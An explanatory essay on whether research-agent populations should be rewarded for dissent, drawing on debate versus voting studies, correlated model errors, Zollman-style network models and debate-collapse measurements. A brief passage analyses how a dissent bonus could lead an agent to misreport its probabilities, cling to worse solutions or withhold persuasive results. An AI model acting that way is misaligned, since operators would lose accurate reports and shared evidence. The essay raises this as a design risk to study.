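# Should automated research agents be rewarded for dissenting from each other?

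## Research agents, debate and three kinds of dissent

A research agent is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments or analyses, and reports results with little human direction. Most research agents in 2026 combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with tools for writing code and launching experiments. Operators increasingly run them in populations, which are groups of agents that work on the same problem or share a pool of computing power, whether or not they communicate. These populations often settle on one hypothesis before there is enough evidence to distinguish it from a better one. One possible remedy is a dissent reward, which is any gain in training reward, credit or compute that an agent receives because its position or work differs from that of the others. Researchers disagree about whether dissent rewards would help, and the answer depends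 largely on which kind of difference earns the reward.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still decided which ideas to pursue, and over the preceding six months they had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

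*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a running system of about ten thousand research agents, in which a few hundred lead agents compete for grants of compute. A human sets the budget and the calls for proposals but assigns no tasks. One group of agents, asked to improve the training of language models, reported a way to reach the same quality with about 30% less compute. Other groups tested the claim without exchanging messages, and they do not yet agree on it.

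### Debate and parallel search

Many agents can work on one question in two quite different ways. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer, read one another's answers, revise over some rounds, and then give a joint answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, set out the usual procedure. Each agent first answers alone. In every later round it receives the question again together with the answers its neighbours gave in the round before, and all agents revise at the same time. After the last round a vote fixes the joint answer. With zero rounds of revision, the procedure reduces to a plain majority vote. (The word "debate" also names a safety technique in which two systems argue opposite sides before a judge, which is a separate subject.)

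In parallel search, agents don't need to agree on an answer at the start. They spread over several hypotheses, each agent or team tests its own, and they use the results to choose between them. The search depends on coverage, the probability that at least one agent is working on the hypothesis that turns out to be right. Unlike a vote, it can succeed when only one agent is right, provided that somebody can recognise the right answer when it arrives.

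### What a majority vote needs

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. With five such agents, the figure rises to 83.7%. Three identical copies of one agent always give the same answer, so their vote is right only 70% of the time.

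The general result is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and voters err independently, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, accuracy falls as the group grows. For example, the majority vote of three independent agents that are each right 40% of the time is right only 35.2% of the time.

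Real groups of models are neither fully independent nor exact copies, and a formula from survey statistics gives a rough measure of where they fall between the two. If *k* voters have errors with an average pairwise correlation of *c*, they carry about as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) independent voters, so three copies of one agent, with a correlation of 1, count as one voter. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven model families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single model scored 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would be expected to reach about 94%. All nine models were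 wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 human annotators, so on some of these items the models may have differed from the annotators in judgement rather than made a mistake.

The problem also does not seem limited to one task or one generation of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more correlated mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on rough numerical estimation and found a correlation of 0.827 between the average errors of two different models, or 0.64 to 0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme items. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. An operator who buys agents from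 several suppliers therefore gets less independence than the number of suppliers suggests.

Still, at least one agent in the group often has the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on a benchmark of Colombian law and reports 84.3% accuracy for the majority vote and 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined groups of three agents on six benchmarks. The agents split two against one on 39.1% of the samples, and the lone agent was right in 25.5% of those splits. Always knowing when to side with the lone agent would therefore have raised accuracy by about ten percentage points.

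When Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a small model, debate was less accurate than a majority vote. Average accuracy was 72.1% for one agent, 76.9% for a majority vote and 73.8% for the best of their debate procedures. They explain the result with a simple model of belief, in which a debate can raise or lower an agent's confidence in the right answer but doesn't change it on average. Suppose an agent starts with ten units of confidence, seven on the right answer and three on a wrong one. It then reads three answers from peers of the same quality and adds one unit for each. On average, 2.1 of those units go to the right answer and 0.9 to the wrong one, so the agent ends with 9.1 of its 13 units on the right answer, which is still 70%.

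That conclusion depends on the assumption that agents only count one another's answers and cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a rival theory by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat the initial vote under certain further conditions. Debates change some wrong answers to right ones and some right answers to wrong ones, so measurement is needed to determine which theory fits a given group.

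### Holding, stating and working on a hypothesis

A minority hypothesis is one that few agents in the population believe or work on. An agent can dissent by believing such a hypothesis, stating it, or working on it, and it can do any one of these without the others.

The philosopher Will Fleisher, in *Rational Endorsement*, gives the example of Ellie, an entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. A newer hypothesis holds that the colours are signals between moths. Ellie thinks the majority view is more probable, but she takes up the newer one because few people are testing it. She publishes in its favour and defends it against objections, though outside work she admits that she does not believe it. Fleisher argues that her conduct is rational and calls her attitude endorsement. To endorse a theory, she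 must consider it a live option, one that she does not know to be false, but she need not think it the most likely. Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, likewise argue that scientists may publish conclusions they do not believe.

Ellie works on a hypothesis and states it without believing it. Language models sometimes do the opposite, stating the majority's answer while some trace of a different one remains inside them. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. When a model went along with them, the experimenters decoded its internal activity at the moment of answering and looked for the original middle step, Spain. In one model,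 this step ranked among the 100 most prominent words 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated control did. The difference was 22 and 24 points in two other models. In the fourth it was only 3 points, but it rose to 25 when the experimenters hid the model's own earlier answer.

Ni and Zou call this a represented premise rather than a belief. Whether language models have beliefs is a hard question, but an operator rarely needs to settle it. The operator can use the answer an agent gives alone and in private as a proxy for what it believes, and its public answer as a proxy for what it states. The agent's experiments and use of compute show what it works on.

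The third kind of dissent may matter most for a research community. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) considered the proposal that all scientists should believe the better-supported theory while some pursue the other, since the community cares about how its members divide their work rather than their beliefs. He thought the proposal incomplete. A scientist who wants only to hold true beliefs has good reason to pursue the better-supported theory too, because work on a theory that is probably false is likely to lead to more false beliefs. Pursuing the weaker theory begins to look reasonable only when the scientist is considered as a member of a group.

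### Rewards and instructions

An operator who wants more dissent can change the training, the allocation of resources, or the prompt. A reward in training adjusts the model's parameters so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. *DPEPO* (2026) is a method for training agents that make several attempts in parallel. It rewards each attempt as a whole and adds a reward at each step for actions that do not repeat one another within an attempt or across the parallel ones. Allocating credit or compute changes what the model can do next without changing the model itself. In the system of Asaria and colleagues, three automated judges score every grant proposal, and one considers only whether the proposal is a risk worth taking.

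An instruction to disagree is not a reward, even if it mentions one, because the agent receives nothing. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tested a prompt that promised debating agents a fixed payoff for each correct answer. The promise did not significantly reduce how often agents abandoned correct answers for wrong ones, and in many cases they did so more often. Nobody had trained the models on that payoff, so this kind of failure is not evidence against real rewards.

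Instructing agents to disagree can also produce plenty of disagreement without changing many of their choices. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), researchers privately told one member of a two-agent committee to oppose the other's message. Agents given this instruction reported leaning towards disagreement in 76.0% of cases but changed their choice in only 7.7%, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. The paper recommends giving the members different information, environments or tools instead, but leaves a direct test of this to later work.

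### The case for variety and the case for paying only for truth

The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that deep discoveries will come from varied groups of AI agents rather than a single superior one. They expect variety to have three benefits. First, a mixed group searches more possible solutions, since a method that stalls for one member may work for another. Second, it keeps rival hypotheses alive for longer. They cite research on peptic ulcers, where an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause. Work on the bacterial hypothesis nearly stopped, but a few dissenters kept it going until decisive evidence arrived in the 1980s. Third, cautious members can keep the group reliable while bold ones try long shots, and Singer and Garzino Demo think a single investigator can hardly do both.

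They do not think it is enough to ask one model to play devil's advocate, because a critic drawn from the same model shares its blind spots. They want agents that differ in training data and architecture, and a competitive ecosystem that "rewards divergence", but they do not want every agent to be a contrarian. Their evidence comes from the history of science and from mathematical and computer models of communities, and they report no trial of their own with AI agents. The measurements of shared error support their view that present models are too alike, but also suggest that using models from several families will not be enough to fix this. However, Kohli did not test the deeper differences in architecture that they have in mind.

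One objection to this is that an agent can earn a reward for disagreement without being right. In the splits that *Minority Sentinel* counted, the lone agent was wrong about three times out of four, so a bonus for dissenting alone would have mostly rewarded errors.

A bonus for dissent can distort what agents report, much as a winner-take-all prize can distort forecasts. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected payment by reporting the probabilities they actually hold. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) explains that paying only the top-ranked forecaster removes this incentive, encourages risky reports and leads competitors to spend effort predicting one another instead of the event. Now suppose a research agent gives a hypothesis a 70% chance, which is also the average among the agents. If it reports a probability *r*, it loses (1 − *r*)² when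 the hypothesis is true and *r*² when it is false, so its expected loss is smallest when it reports 0.7. If it also earns a bonus of 0.2 times the distance between its report and the average, its best report becomes 0.6 or 0.8, and the operator sees a disagreement even though the agent agrees with the average.

This argument is stronger against rewarding agents for the opinions they state than for the work they do. An agent that tests an unlikely hypothesis and reports the result honestly misleads nobody, just as Ellie would not mislead her colleagues by running experiments on moths. A defender of dissent rewards can also cite Kitcher's point that if every agent follows the best-supported hypothesis, nobody may be left to test the others. The critic can still reply that testing unlikely hypotheses takes compute away from testing likely ones, and that an agent may choose odd projects because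 they are odd.

Singer and Garzino Demo offer some support both for rewarding successful dissent and for rewarding dissent itself. They credit human science with giving outsized rewards to *successful* contrarians, whose minority hypotheses turned out well, but in the AI ecosystem they would like to see, the reward attaches to divergence. A reward for success comes only after somebody has found a reason to start on the unpopular hypothesis, while a reward for divergence can be given from the first day, before anyone knows whether the hypothesis is any good.

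## When early agreement harms a research community

Agreement can harm a research group when it comes before the evidence could have separated the favoured hypothesis from a better one. This is premature consensus; agreement after a decisive test does no harm. Premature consensus is common on some problems and rare on others, so an operator should examine the problem before choosing a remedy. Since the 1990s, economists and philosophers have studied the question with simple models of scientific communities. In these models, a group can settle on the worse of two methods even when every member is honest and reasons correctly.

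### Two methods and a network

The economists Bala and Goyal introduced the basic model in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied it to science in 2007. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains it with the example of doctors who choose between two drugs. Everyone knows that drug A works half the time. Drug B is new, and its success rate is either slightly above or slightly below one half. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is the better drug. The same round then repeats many times:

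1. Each doctor prescribes the drug that they currently think better, which is B if their belief is above 0.5 and A otherwise.
2. They treat a fixed number of patients and count the successes.
3. They see their own results and those of their neighbours in a communication network.
4. They update their belief in B by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

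A run ends when every doctor uses A, or when every doctor is almost certain that B is better.

Suppose B's success rate is either 0.5 + *e* or 0.5 − *e*. By Bayes' rule, each success with B that a doctor sees multiplies the doctor's odds that B has the higher rate by (0.5 + *e*) / (0.5 − *e*), and each failure divides them by the same number. Results with A don't change these odds, because everyone already knows how well A works.

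This result depends mainly on two assumptions. The doctors learn about B only if somebody prescribes it, and nobody prescribes a drug they think is worse just to learn about it. The second assumption is exaggerated but reasonable for scientists, who earn posts, grants and prizes for present successes and may prefer to leave exploring to others.

### How bad luck ends the search

Suppose four research agents can use an old method, A, which succeeds half the time, or a new one, B. B succeeds 60% of the time, but the agents think its rate might instead be 40%. Each success with B multiplies the odds that it is the better method by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Agent 1 gives B a 0.7 probability of being better and agent 3 gives it 0.6, so each of them tests B ten times. Agents 2 and 4 give it 0.4 and use A. Agent 1 gets five successes and five failures, which leaves the odds unchanged.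 Agent 3 is unlucky and gets three successes and seven failures, which divides the odds by about five. A method as good as B does at least this badly about 5.5% of the time.

If all four agents see all the results, agent 1's belief in B falls from 0.7 to 0.32, agent 3's falls from 0.6 to 0.23, and the other two fall from 0.4 to 0.12. Every agent's belief is now below 0.5, so they all use A. No agent produces any more evidence about B, so their beliefs about it stop changing. The group has permanently abandoned the better method after twenty trials of it, even though no agent made a mistake in reasoning.

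Suppose instead that the agents form a ring, and each sees only the results of the agents on either side of it. Agents 1 and 3 sit opposite each other, so agent 1 never sees agent 3's unlucky results. Agent 1 stays at 0.7 and keeps testing B. On average, B succeeds six times out of ten. If agent 1 gets that result in each of the next three rounds, agents 2 and 4 climb back from 0.12 to 0.6 and start to use B. Their results then reach agent 3. The ring doesn't guarantee that work on B will continue, since agent 1 could have been unlucky too, but one bad batch can no longer stop all of that work at once.

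### Zollman's simulations

In Zollman's 2007 simulations, groups of agents with more communication links agreed sooner but were less likely to agree on the better of two methods. He simulated groups of three to ten agents in a ring, a wheel (a ring with one more agent at the centre, who communicates with all the others), and a complete network, in which all agents communicate with each other. He also tried every possible network of six agents. The two methods' success rates differed by only a tenth of a percentage point, and each agent ran 1,000 trials per round. With rates of 50% and 50.1%, about 46% of the batches from the better method contain fewer than 500 successes and so count against it.

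In a 2010 version, the agents were uncertain about both methods. Each agent kept two numbers for each method, *a* and *b*, and estimated the method's success rate as *a* / (*a* + *b*). It added each new success to *a* and each new failure to *b*. The starting numbers were random values between 0 and 4, which worked like imaginary past successes and failures. Each simulation ran for 10,000 rounds.

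An agent can still get stuck in this version. Suppose it at first estimates that the first method succeeds 25% of the time and the second 75%, while the true rates are 80% and 75%. It uses the second method, gets roughly the results it expected, and never finds out that the first is better. In the simulations, rings again did better than wheels, which did better than complete networks.

Larger starting numbers make an agent more stubborn. If an agent starts with *a* = *b* = 2 and sees eight successes in twelve trials, its estimate rises from 50% to 62.5%. If it starts with *a* = *b* = 200, the same evidence moves it only to 50.5%. When starting numbers could run well into the thousands, the ranking of the networks reversed. Complete networks did best, because their members no longer dropped a method after a little bad luck. Limited communication and extreme starting beliefs each protected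 the group on their own, but together they could keep it from reaching a conclusion. Rings and wheels got worse, because many of those groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

The successful groups had what Zollman calls transient diversity. Their members tested different hypotheses for long enough to compare them, and then came to agree. A group whose members never change their minds also has diversity, but cannot benefit from it.

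### The peptic ulcer case

Zollman, like Singer and Garzino Demo, uses the historical example of research on peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. Two bacteriologists proposed in 1875 that bacteria cause these ulcers, and at about the same time other scientists began to blame stomach acid. In the influential 1954 study, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria living in their stomachs. He concluded that earlier sightings came from contamination, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly.

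A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, but he could not get his results published, and the authorities fined him. In 1979 Robin Warren saw the bacteria by using a different stain. His colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution of them, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two men received a Nobel Prize in 2005. On Zollman's reading, Palmer's study had the same effect as agent 3's unlucky batch. It reached everyone, and almost nobody kept gathering evidence about bacteria.

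The bacterial explanation of ulcers seems to have had little support even before Palmer's study. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, just before that study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and just one discussed the idea in any detail. The word "acid", alone or as part of a longer word, appeared in 145. Early bacterial findings had failed to replicate, surgeons were having success with an operation that reduced acid, and many doctors blamed stress.

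The search covered one database and left out work in other languages, but it suggests that most researchers had dropped the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published. Radomski and colleagues also doubt that historians will easily find a better example, since an error that spreads widely also reaches more people who might notice it. The case still shows how much a field can lose when hardly anyone works on the right hypothesis, but it is only weak evidence that too much communication was the cause.

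### Conditions a designer can check

Rosenstock and colleagues found that limited communication helped in Zollman's model only when the agents had trouble telling the methods apart, and they identified three conditions that make this difficulty likely. They ran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings to test Zollman's view that sparse networks would keep their advantage however much the methods differed.

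- **The methods are almost equally good.** With ten agents and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage over the complete network was less than two percentage points when the success rates were 50% and 51%. It vanished once the better method reached 52.5%.
- **Agents change course on small batches of results.** With rates of 50% and 51%, the advantage grew as the number of trials per round fell, because small batches mislead more often.
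- **The group is small.** With 100 agents and rates of 50% and 50.1%, complete networks found the better method in 99.12% of runs and rings found it in all of them. The complete networks needed 20 rounds on average and the rings needed 1,977.

An operator can roughly estimate the risk by comparing the expected difference between the methods with the noise in one round of results. For a method that succeeds about half the time, the typical error in a success rate from *n* trials is 0.5 / √*n*. If ten agents each run 1,000 trials of the new method, the typical error in their pooled result is half a percentage point. A true difference of 0.1 points is only a fifth of that error, so one round gives almost no evidence about which method is better. A difference of 1 point is twice the error and a difference of 2.5 points is five times the error, which is consistent with the ring's advantage disappearing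 over that range. For research agents that compare training methods, the operator would compare the expected improvement with the variation between repeated runs of the same method.

The operator should also ask whether the evidence depends on what the agents choose to do. If two hypotheses predict different outcomes of the same experiment, anyone who runs it learns about both, and a group that favours the wrong one will soon find out. The model also does not apply to a debate in which the agents run no experiments. Early agreement can do harm there too, but by changing correct answers to wrong ones, since there is no new evidence to cut off.

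Even where all the conditions for harm hold, Rosenstock and colleagues do not recommend hiding results, because the conditions amount to a shortage of good data and limited communication leaves each agent with even less. They instead suggest using agents that keep testing a method after it looks worse, or setting how much data the group needs before it accepts or rejects a theory. In the example above, the group would probably have kept B if nobody had been allowed to abandon it before 100 trials.

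They also caution that nobody knows which real communities resemble these models. Transient diversity was needed in every version they discuss, but sparse networks helped in only a small part of the range they tried.

### Why individuals explore too little

The agents in Zollman's model never test a method they think is worse. Kummerfeld and Zollman let agents do so in a 2016 model, which Rosenstock and colleagues describe and re-test. Eight agents choose between a safe action that always yields 0 and a risky one that yields 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 9. Each agent usually takes the action with the better average so far, but tries the other with a fixed probability.

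Rosenstock and colleagues found that agents in rings earned more than agents in complete networks when the exploration rate was 5%, but less when it was 35%. Both differences faded as the risky action became more clearly the better one. A group whose members explore enough on their own can therefore benefit from sharing everything.

Individuals may not explore enough on their own. Zollman, in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field, calls exploration a type of public good, since one agent bears the burden and the whole group benefits. Suppose that an agent gives up 1 unit of reward to test an unpopular hypothesis, because the test will probably fail, and that the result is worth 0.3 units to each of ten agents, including the one that runs the test. The group gains 3 units in total for the 1 given up, but the agent that runs the test gets back only 0.3, so it is better off waiting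 for another agent to run it. If all ten agents reason this way, nobody runs the test. An extra reward of slightly more than 0.7 units for running the test would be enough to change an agent's decision.

This is the main theoretical argument for an incentive. It supports rewarding agents for the work they do, but not for saying that they disagree, because a statement produces no evidence that the other agents can use.

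The argument also assumes that agents choose their own work and care about their own rewards. Scientists mostly do, and nobody can simply order them to study something else, which is why Kummerfeld and Zollman saw a role for funding bodies and prizes. An operator who assigns tasks to automated agents can put some of them on the unpopular hypothesis directly. The argument is stronger for a system like Asaria and colleagues', where lead agents compete for compute and no human assigns the tasks.

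### What it costs to keep variety alive

Apart from exploration, Zollman's review lists several ways to maintain variety in a group: sparse networks, unreasonably strong opinions, subgroups that ignore each other, and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs). They all keep someone working on a method that others have given up. They also delay agreement, and some are likely to split a community into lasting camps.

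Most of these measures would make poor policy for human science. Restricting communication can slow a field for years, with no benefit if the problem is easy. Simulated groups do better with a little confirmation bias but become divided when there is a lot of it, and nobody knows how to give scientists the right amount.

Other mechanisms help only some of the people involved. In models where a dominant group ignores a marginalised group's findings, the marginalised group tends to reach the truth more often because it learns from everybody. The dominant group may stay wrong, and its treatment of the others is unjust in any case. Companies that keep their results secret gain in a similar way, because the rest of the field has less evidence and explores for longer, and the companies can learn from everything it finds.

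A better approach is to leave communication open and directly divide the work among different lines of research. A funder can give most of its money to the promising lines and reserve a smaller share for the others, including long-term grants for laboratories that cannot easily switch topics. When experts disagree about which lines are promising, the funder can hold a lottery among proposals that meet a basic standard.

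Two other measures look worthwhile, and neither depends on anyone reasoning badly. Governments could require companies to publish their research after a delay, although this might make companies less willing to fund it. Institutions could also recruit researchers from more varied backgrounds and promote the work of those their colleagues tend to overlook.

Under direct funding, the individuals who take the unlikely projects will make fewer discoveries and receive less credit, so it would be fair to compensate them. This is close to a dissent reward for work, but it compensates them for a risk the funder asked them to take, so it doesn't reward every kind of difference.

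Short periods of isolation can also help researchers check a result. In the Event Horizon Telescope project, four teams each produced an image of the same black hole without contact, and compared the images only at the end. The match was more convincing because no team could have picked up another's mistake. This kind of isolation keeps several tests of one hypothesis independent, while transient diversity requires testing several hypotheses.

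In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024) argue that these mechanisms all work for the same reason. They claim that anything that keeps a group's solutions varied for longer will improve the solution it finally settles on, but will also delay agreement. They draw on six families of models. In one, by March, organisations did better when their members were slower to adopt the organisation's beliefs. In another, by Derex and Boyd, players combine ingredients into medicines and can use each successful medicine as an ingredient in the next. Small groups that met only occasionally did better than a population in which everyone could see everything, because the groups discovered different medicines that they could later combine.

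For this principle, Smaldino and colleagues assume that the problem is well defined and too hard for one individual to solve, that everyone agrees on how good a solution is, and that each individual adopts the best solution they know. They also assume that members share information willingly and have the same goals. The apparent exceptions arise mainly when problems are easy or members' incentives conflict.

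A dissent reward could itself create such a conflict. An agent rewarded for being different has a reason to keep a worse solution after seeing a better one, and perhaps to withhold a result that would persuade the others to agree with it. The principle is therefore good evidence for variety, but much weaker evidence for rewarding agents for being different.

### Rugged landscapes

In the models with two methods, the agents know all their options from the start, but research is often more like a search through a huge number of combinations. Landscape models represent a solution as *N* yes-or-no choices, where the value of each choice depends on *K* of the others. If *K* is 0, an agent can improve one choice at a time until it reaches the best solution.

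With a larger *K*, this can fail. Suppose a training method can include two changes, and it scores 0.6 with neither, 0.5 with only the first, 0.4 with only the second and 1.0 with both. An agent that starts with neither change and tries them one at a time finds that each lowers the score, so it stays at 0.6. Modellers call such a point a local peak, and they call a landscape with many local peaks rugged.

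Rugged landscapes strengthen the case for variety. In the two-method model, testing the less popular method helps only if the group might be wrong about it. On a rugged landscape, working on an approach that everyone rightly considers worse can help, because it may lead to a combination that nobody has tried.

In 2007 Lazer and Friedman simulated agents that improved their solutions step by step and learned from their neighbours. Smaldino and colleagues report that densely connected groups did best on simple problems and sparsely connected groups on complex ones.

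Experiments with people both support and contradict this. In 2008 Mason, Jones and Goldstone asked groups of people to search for high payoffs, and less connected groups seemed to do better on the harder searches. In 2012 Mason and Watts found the opposite, as He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) recount in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*. In the 2012 experiment, groups of sixteen people searched a map of hidden payoffs for fifteen rounds, and each person could see the choices and payoffs of three others. Some networks had shorter paths between members, so news could spread faster, and these groups earned more, even on complex maps.

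Mason and Watts explained their result by proposing that people copy each other partially and inaccurately, which preserves some variety even when news travels fast. Later work also suggests that a network's effect depends on how its members use what they see. Barkoczi and Galesic found that this effect varies with the members' strategies for learning from each other. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer found that groups that communicated only from time to time could outperform groups in constant contact.

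He and colleagues then gave the task to groups of sixteen copies of one language model, using the same eight networks and 60 new maps. With the ordinary prompt, the choice of network had no significant effect on payoffs. The copies tended to start at the centre of the map, so no network had much variety to preserve. Adding one sentence that told each copy to pick its first point at random raised payoffs by more than three times the difference between the networks. With that sentence in the prompt, shorter paths led to higher payoffs.

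The experiment used only one model and one kind of search, and standard search algorithms outperformed the language model. Still, it suggests that an operator who runs many copies of a model should first make sure the copies start in different places. Restricting what they see of one another's work would not have helped the ordinary copies and would have hurt the randomised ones.

### Uniform, randomised and personalised advice

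Agents can also lose variety because they all get advice from the same source. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated communities of 100 researchers, each searching for a high-scoring combination of twenty choices. An AI system could advise on only ten of the choices, such as how to analyse data. In each round, a researcher considered copying its most successful neighbour, consulted the AI system, or tried changing one choice within its own expertise. Researchers accepted a change only if it improved their score.

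In the first set of simulations, the AI system advised every researcher to copy the ten relevant choices of the most successful one. This reduced variety by 25% on average. The advice improved the final result only when the two halves of the problem were nearly independent, and mainly when researchers consulted the system at low or moderate rates. When the halves depended more on each other, the advice made little difference at best, and heavy use of it made the result worse.

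Early results could also mislead an operator into keeping the system. The advice always brought substantial progress in the first few rounds, but in communities where each researcher could explore fifteen of the twenty choices unaided, those gains often turned into losses by the end.

Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two remedies. With randomised advice, the system recommended the choices of a random researcher from the top tenth. This worked well when the two halves of the problem were independent but failed when they depended on each other, because a good set of choices for one researcher may not suit another's approach. With personalised advice, the system used a researcher's whole solution to recommend the single change that would improve it most. This helped under a much wider range of conditions, and randomised advice was slightly better only when the halves were completely independent.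 At low rates of use, personalised advice also preserved variety or even increased it slightly.

The simulation's assumptions favour personalised advice. The system has access to the true value of every change it considers, although a version that sometimes made mistakes did only slightly worse. The simulated researchers can also tell at once whether a change is an improvement, so bad advice wastes a round but never misleads them. Real advice can look sound and turn out to be wrong much later. Fazelpour and colleagues also warn that personalisation might reinforce people's existing biases.

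The failure of randomised advice is probably the result most relevant to dissent rewards. A bonus for any difference from the majority would resemble randomised advice, because it would push agents toward different choices whether or not those choices fit the rest of their work.

### Rival theories inside one agent

Variety may not require agents that disagree with each other. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) describes a model in which each agent holds two rival theories at once. For each theory, an agent separately records what the theory predicts and how strongly the evidence supports it. Agents can share their predictions, their levels of support, or both. For comparison, the model also includes agents that combine everything they learn into a single set of estimates.

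The example is a simplified version of an eighteenth-century dispute about burning. In one theory, burning materials release a substance called phlogiston and so lose mass, while in the other they take up oxygen and so gain mass. In the first experiment, sixteen agents saw mass fall for 80 rounds and then rise. They came to favour phlogiston, became uncertain after the change, and then switched to oxygen.

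In the second experiment, mass rose throughout. Eight agents observed only the change in mass, and the other eight observed only how much gas the burning material took up. When they shared only their predictions, the gas observers favoured phlogiston and the mass observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared their levels of support, both groups came to favour oxygen.

The third experiment again used the change from falling to rising mass. Four agents had full evidence of the change, while twenty saw only weak signs of it. When the agents shared their levels of support, the twenty became almost certain of the oxygen theory. Without that sharing, they did not become almost certain within the simulation's 600 rounds. Research agents might likewise do better to share both what each hypothesis predicts and how well it is doing, since an agent that reports only its best estimate doesn't show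 whether another hypothesis is doing nearly as well.

Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that such agents make more discoveries. In their work, both theories are available from the beginning, and the agents do not choose their own experiments. The group in Zollman's model gets trapped because its members do choose. An agent that keeps a rival theory in mind but tests only its favourite produces no new evidence about the rival, so the operator would still have to make sure that somebody tests the rival.

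## Measuring whether debate destroys or repairs correct answers

Debate can correct wrong answers, but it can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. An operator can measure both effects by giving the agents questions with known answers, recording each agent's answer before it reads the others, and comparing the majority answer before debate with the majority answer after it.

Early research on multi-agent debate looked mainly at final accuracy. In 2023 Du and colleagues had several copies of a language model exchange answers over a few rounds, and reported better factual accuracy and reasoning. Liang and colleagues used debate to encourage more varied thinking, and Chan and colleagues used debating agents to evaluate text. Critics soon asked whether the gains came from the discussion or simply from combining several answers, and Choi and colleagues set out to settle that question.

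### The four possible outcomes

A panel's first majority answer can be right or wrong, and so can its final one, which gives four possible outcomes. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) counted these outcomes in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, where three copies of the language model GLM-4.6 debated 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

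| | Final majority right | Final majority wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First majority right** | 146 preserved | 6 collapses | 152 |
| **First majority wrong** | 5 corrections | 43 unrepaired | 48 |
| **Total** | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%, but the debates destroyed six correct answers and repaired five wrong ones. A small net change can hide much more turnover than this. On 198 graduate-level science questions, three copies of another model, Mistral Small 4, had 20 collapses and 21 corrections. Accuracy rose by half a point, although the group had lost a sixth of its correct majorities.

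When the GLM-4.6 copies debated, they corrected 10.4% of their wrong majority answers and overturned 3.9% of their right ones. Accuracy still fell, because they started with about three times as many right majority answers as wrong ones. If a share *a* of the initial majority answers is right, debate improves accuracy only when (1 − *a*) × the correction rate is greater than *a* × the collapse rate. The correction rate therefore has to be more than 3.2 times the collapse rate at 76% initial accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%, so debate is riskier for agents that are usually right.

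An operator also needs enough questions. The typical random error in the difference between corrections and collapses is about the square root of their sum. For GLM-4.6 the difference is one question and the error is about 3.3, so 200 questions are too few to tell whether debate helps or hurts this group.

### When collapses happen and which models have them

Li and colleagues recorded 6,925 debates, each among three copies of the same model, using six different models. The copies answered separately, then revised their answers over three rounds in which each could see all the current answers. They were prompted to change an answer only if they found a genuine logical error in their own reasoning, but 253 debates still collapsed. The correct majority first broke in round 1 in 149 of these (59%), in round 2 in 47, and in round 3 in 57, so an operator who watches only the first round will miss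 about two in five collapses.

A wider comparison of fourteen models found large differences between families in the share of correct majorities that debate destroyed. The average was zero for the one DeepSeek model, 0.3% for Google's models, 1.5% for OpenAI's, 2.2% for Anthropic's, 8.5% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 10.2% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and 25.1% for Alibaba's Qwen models.

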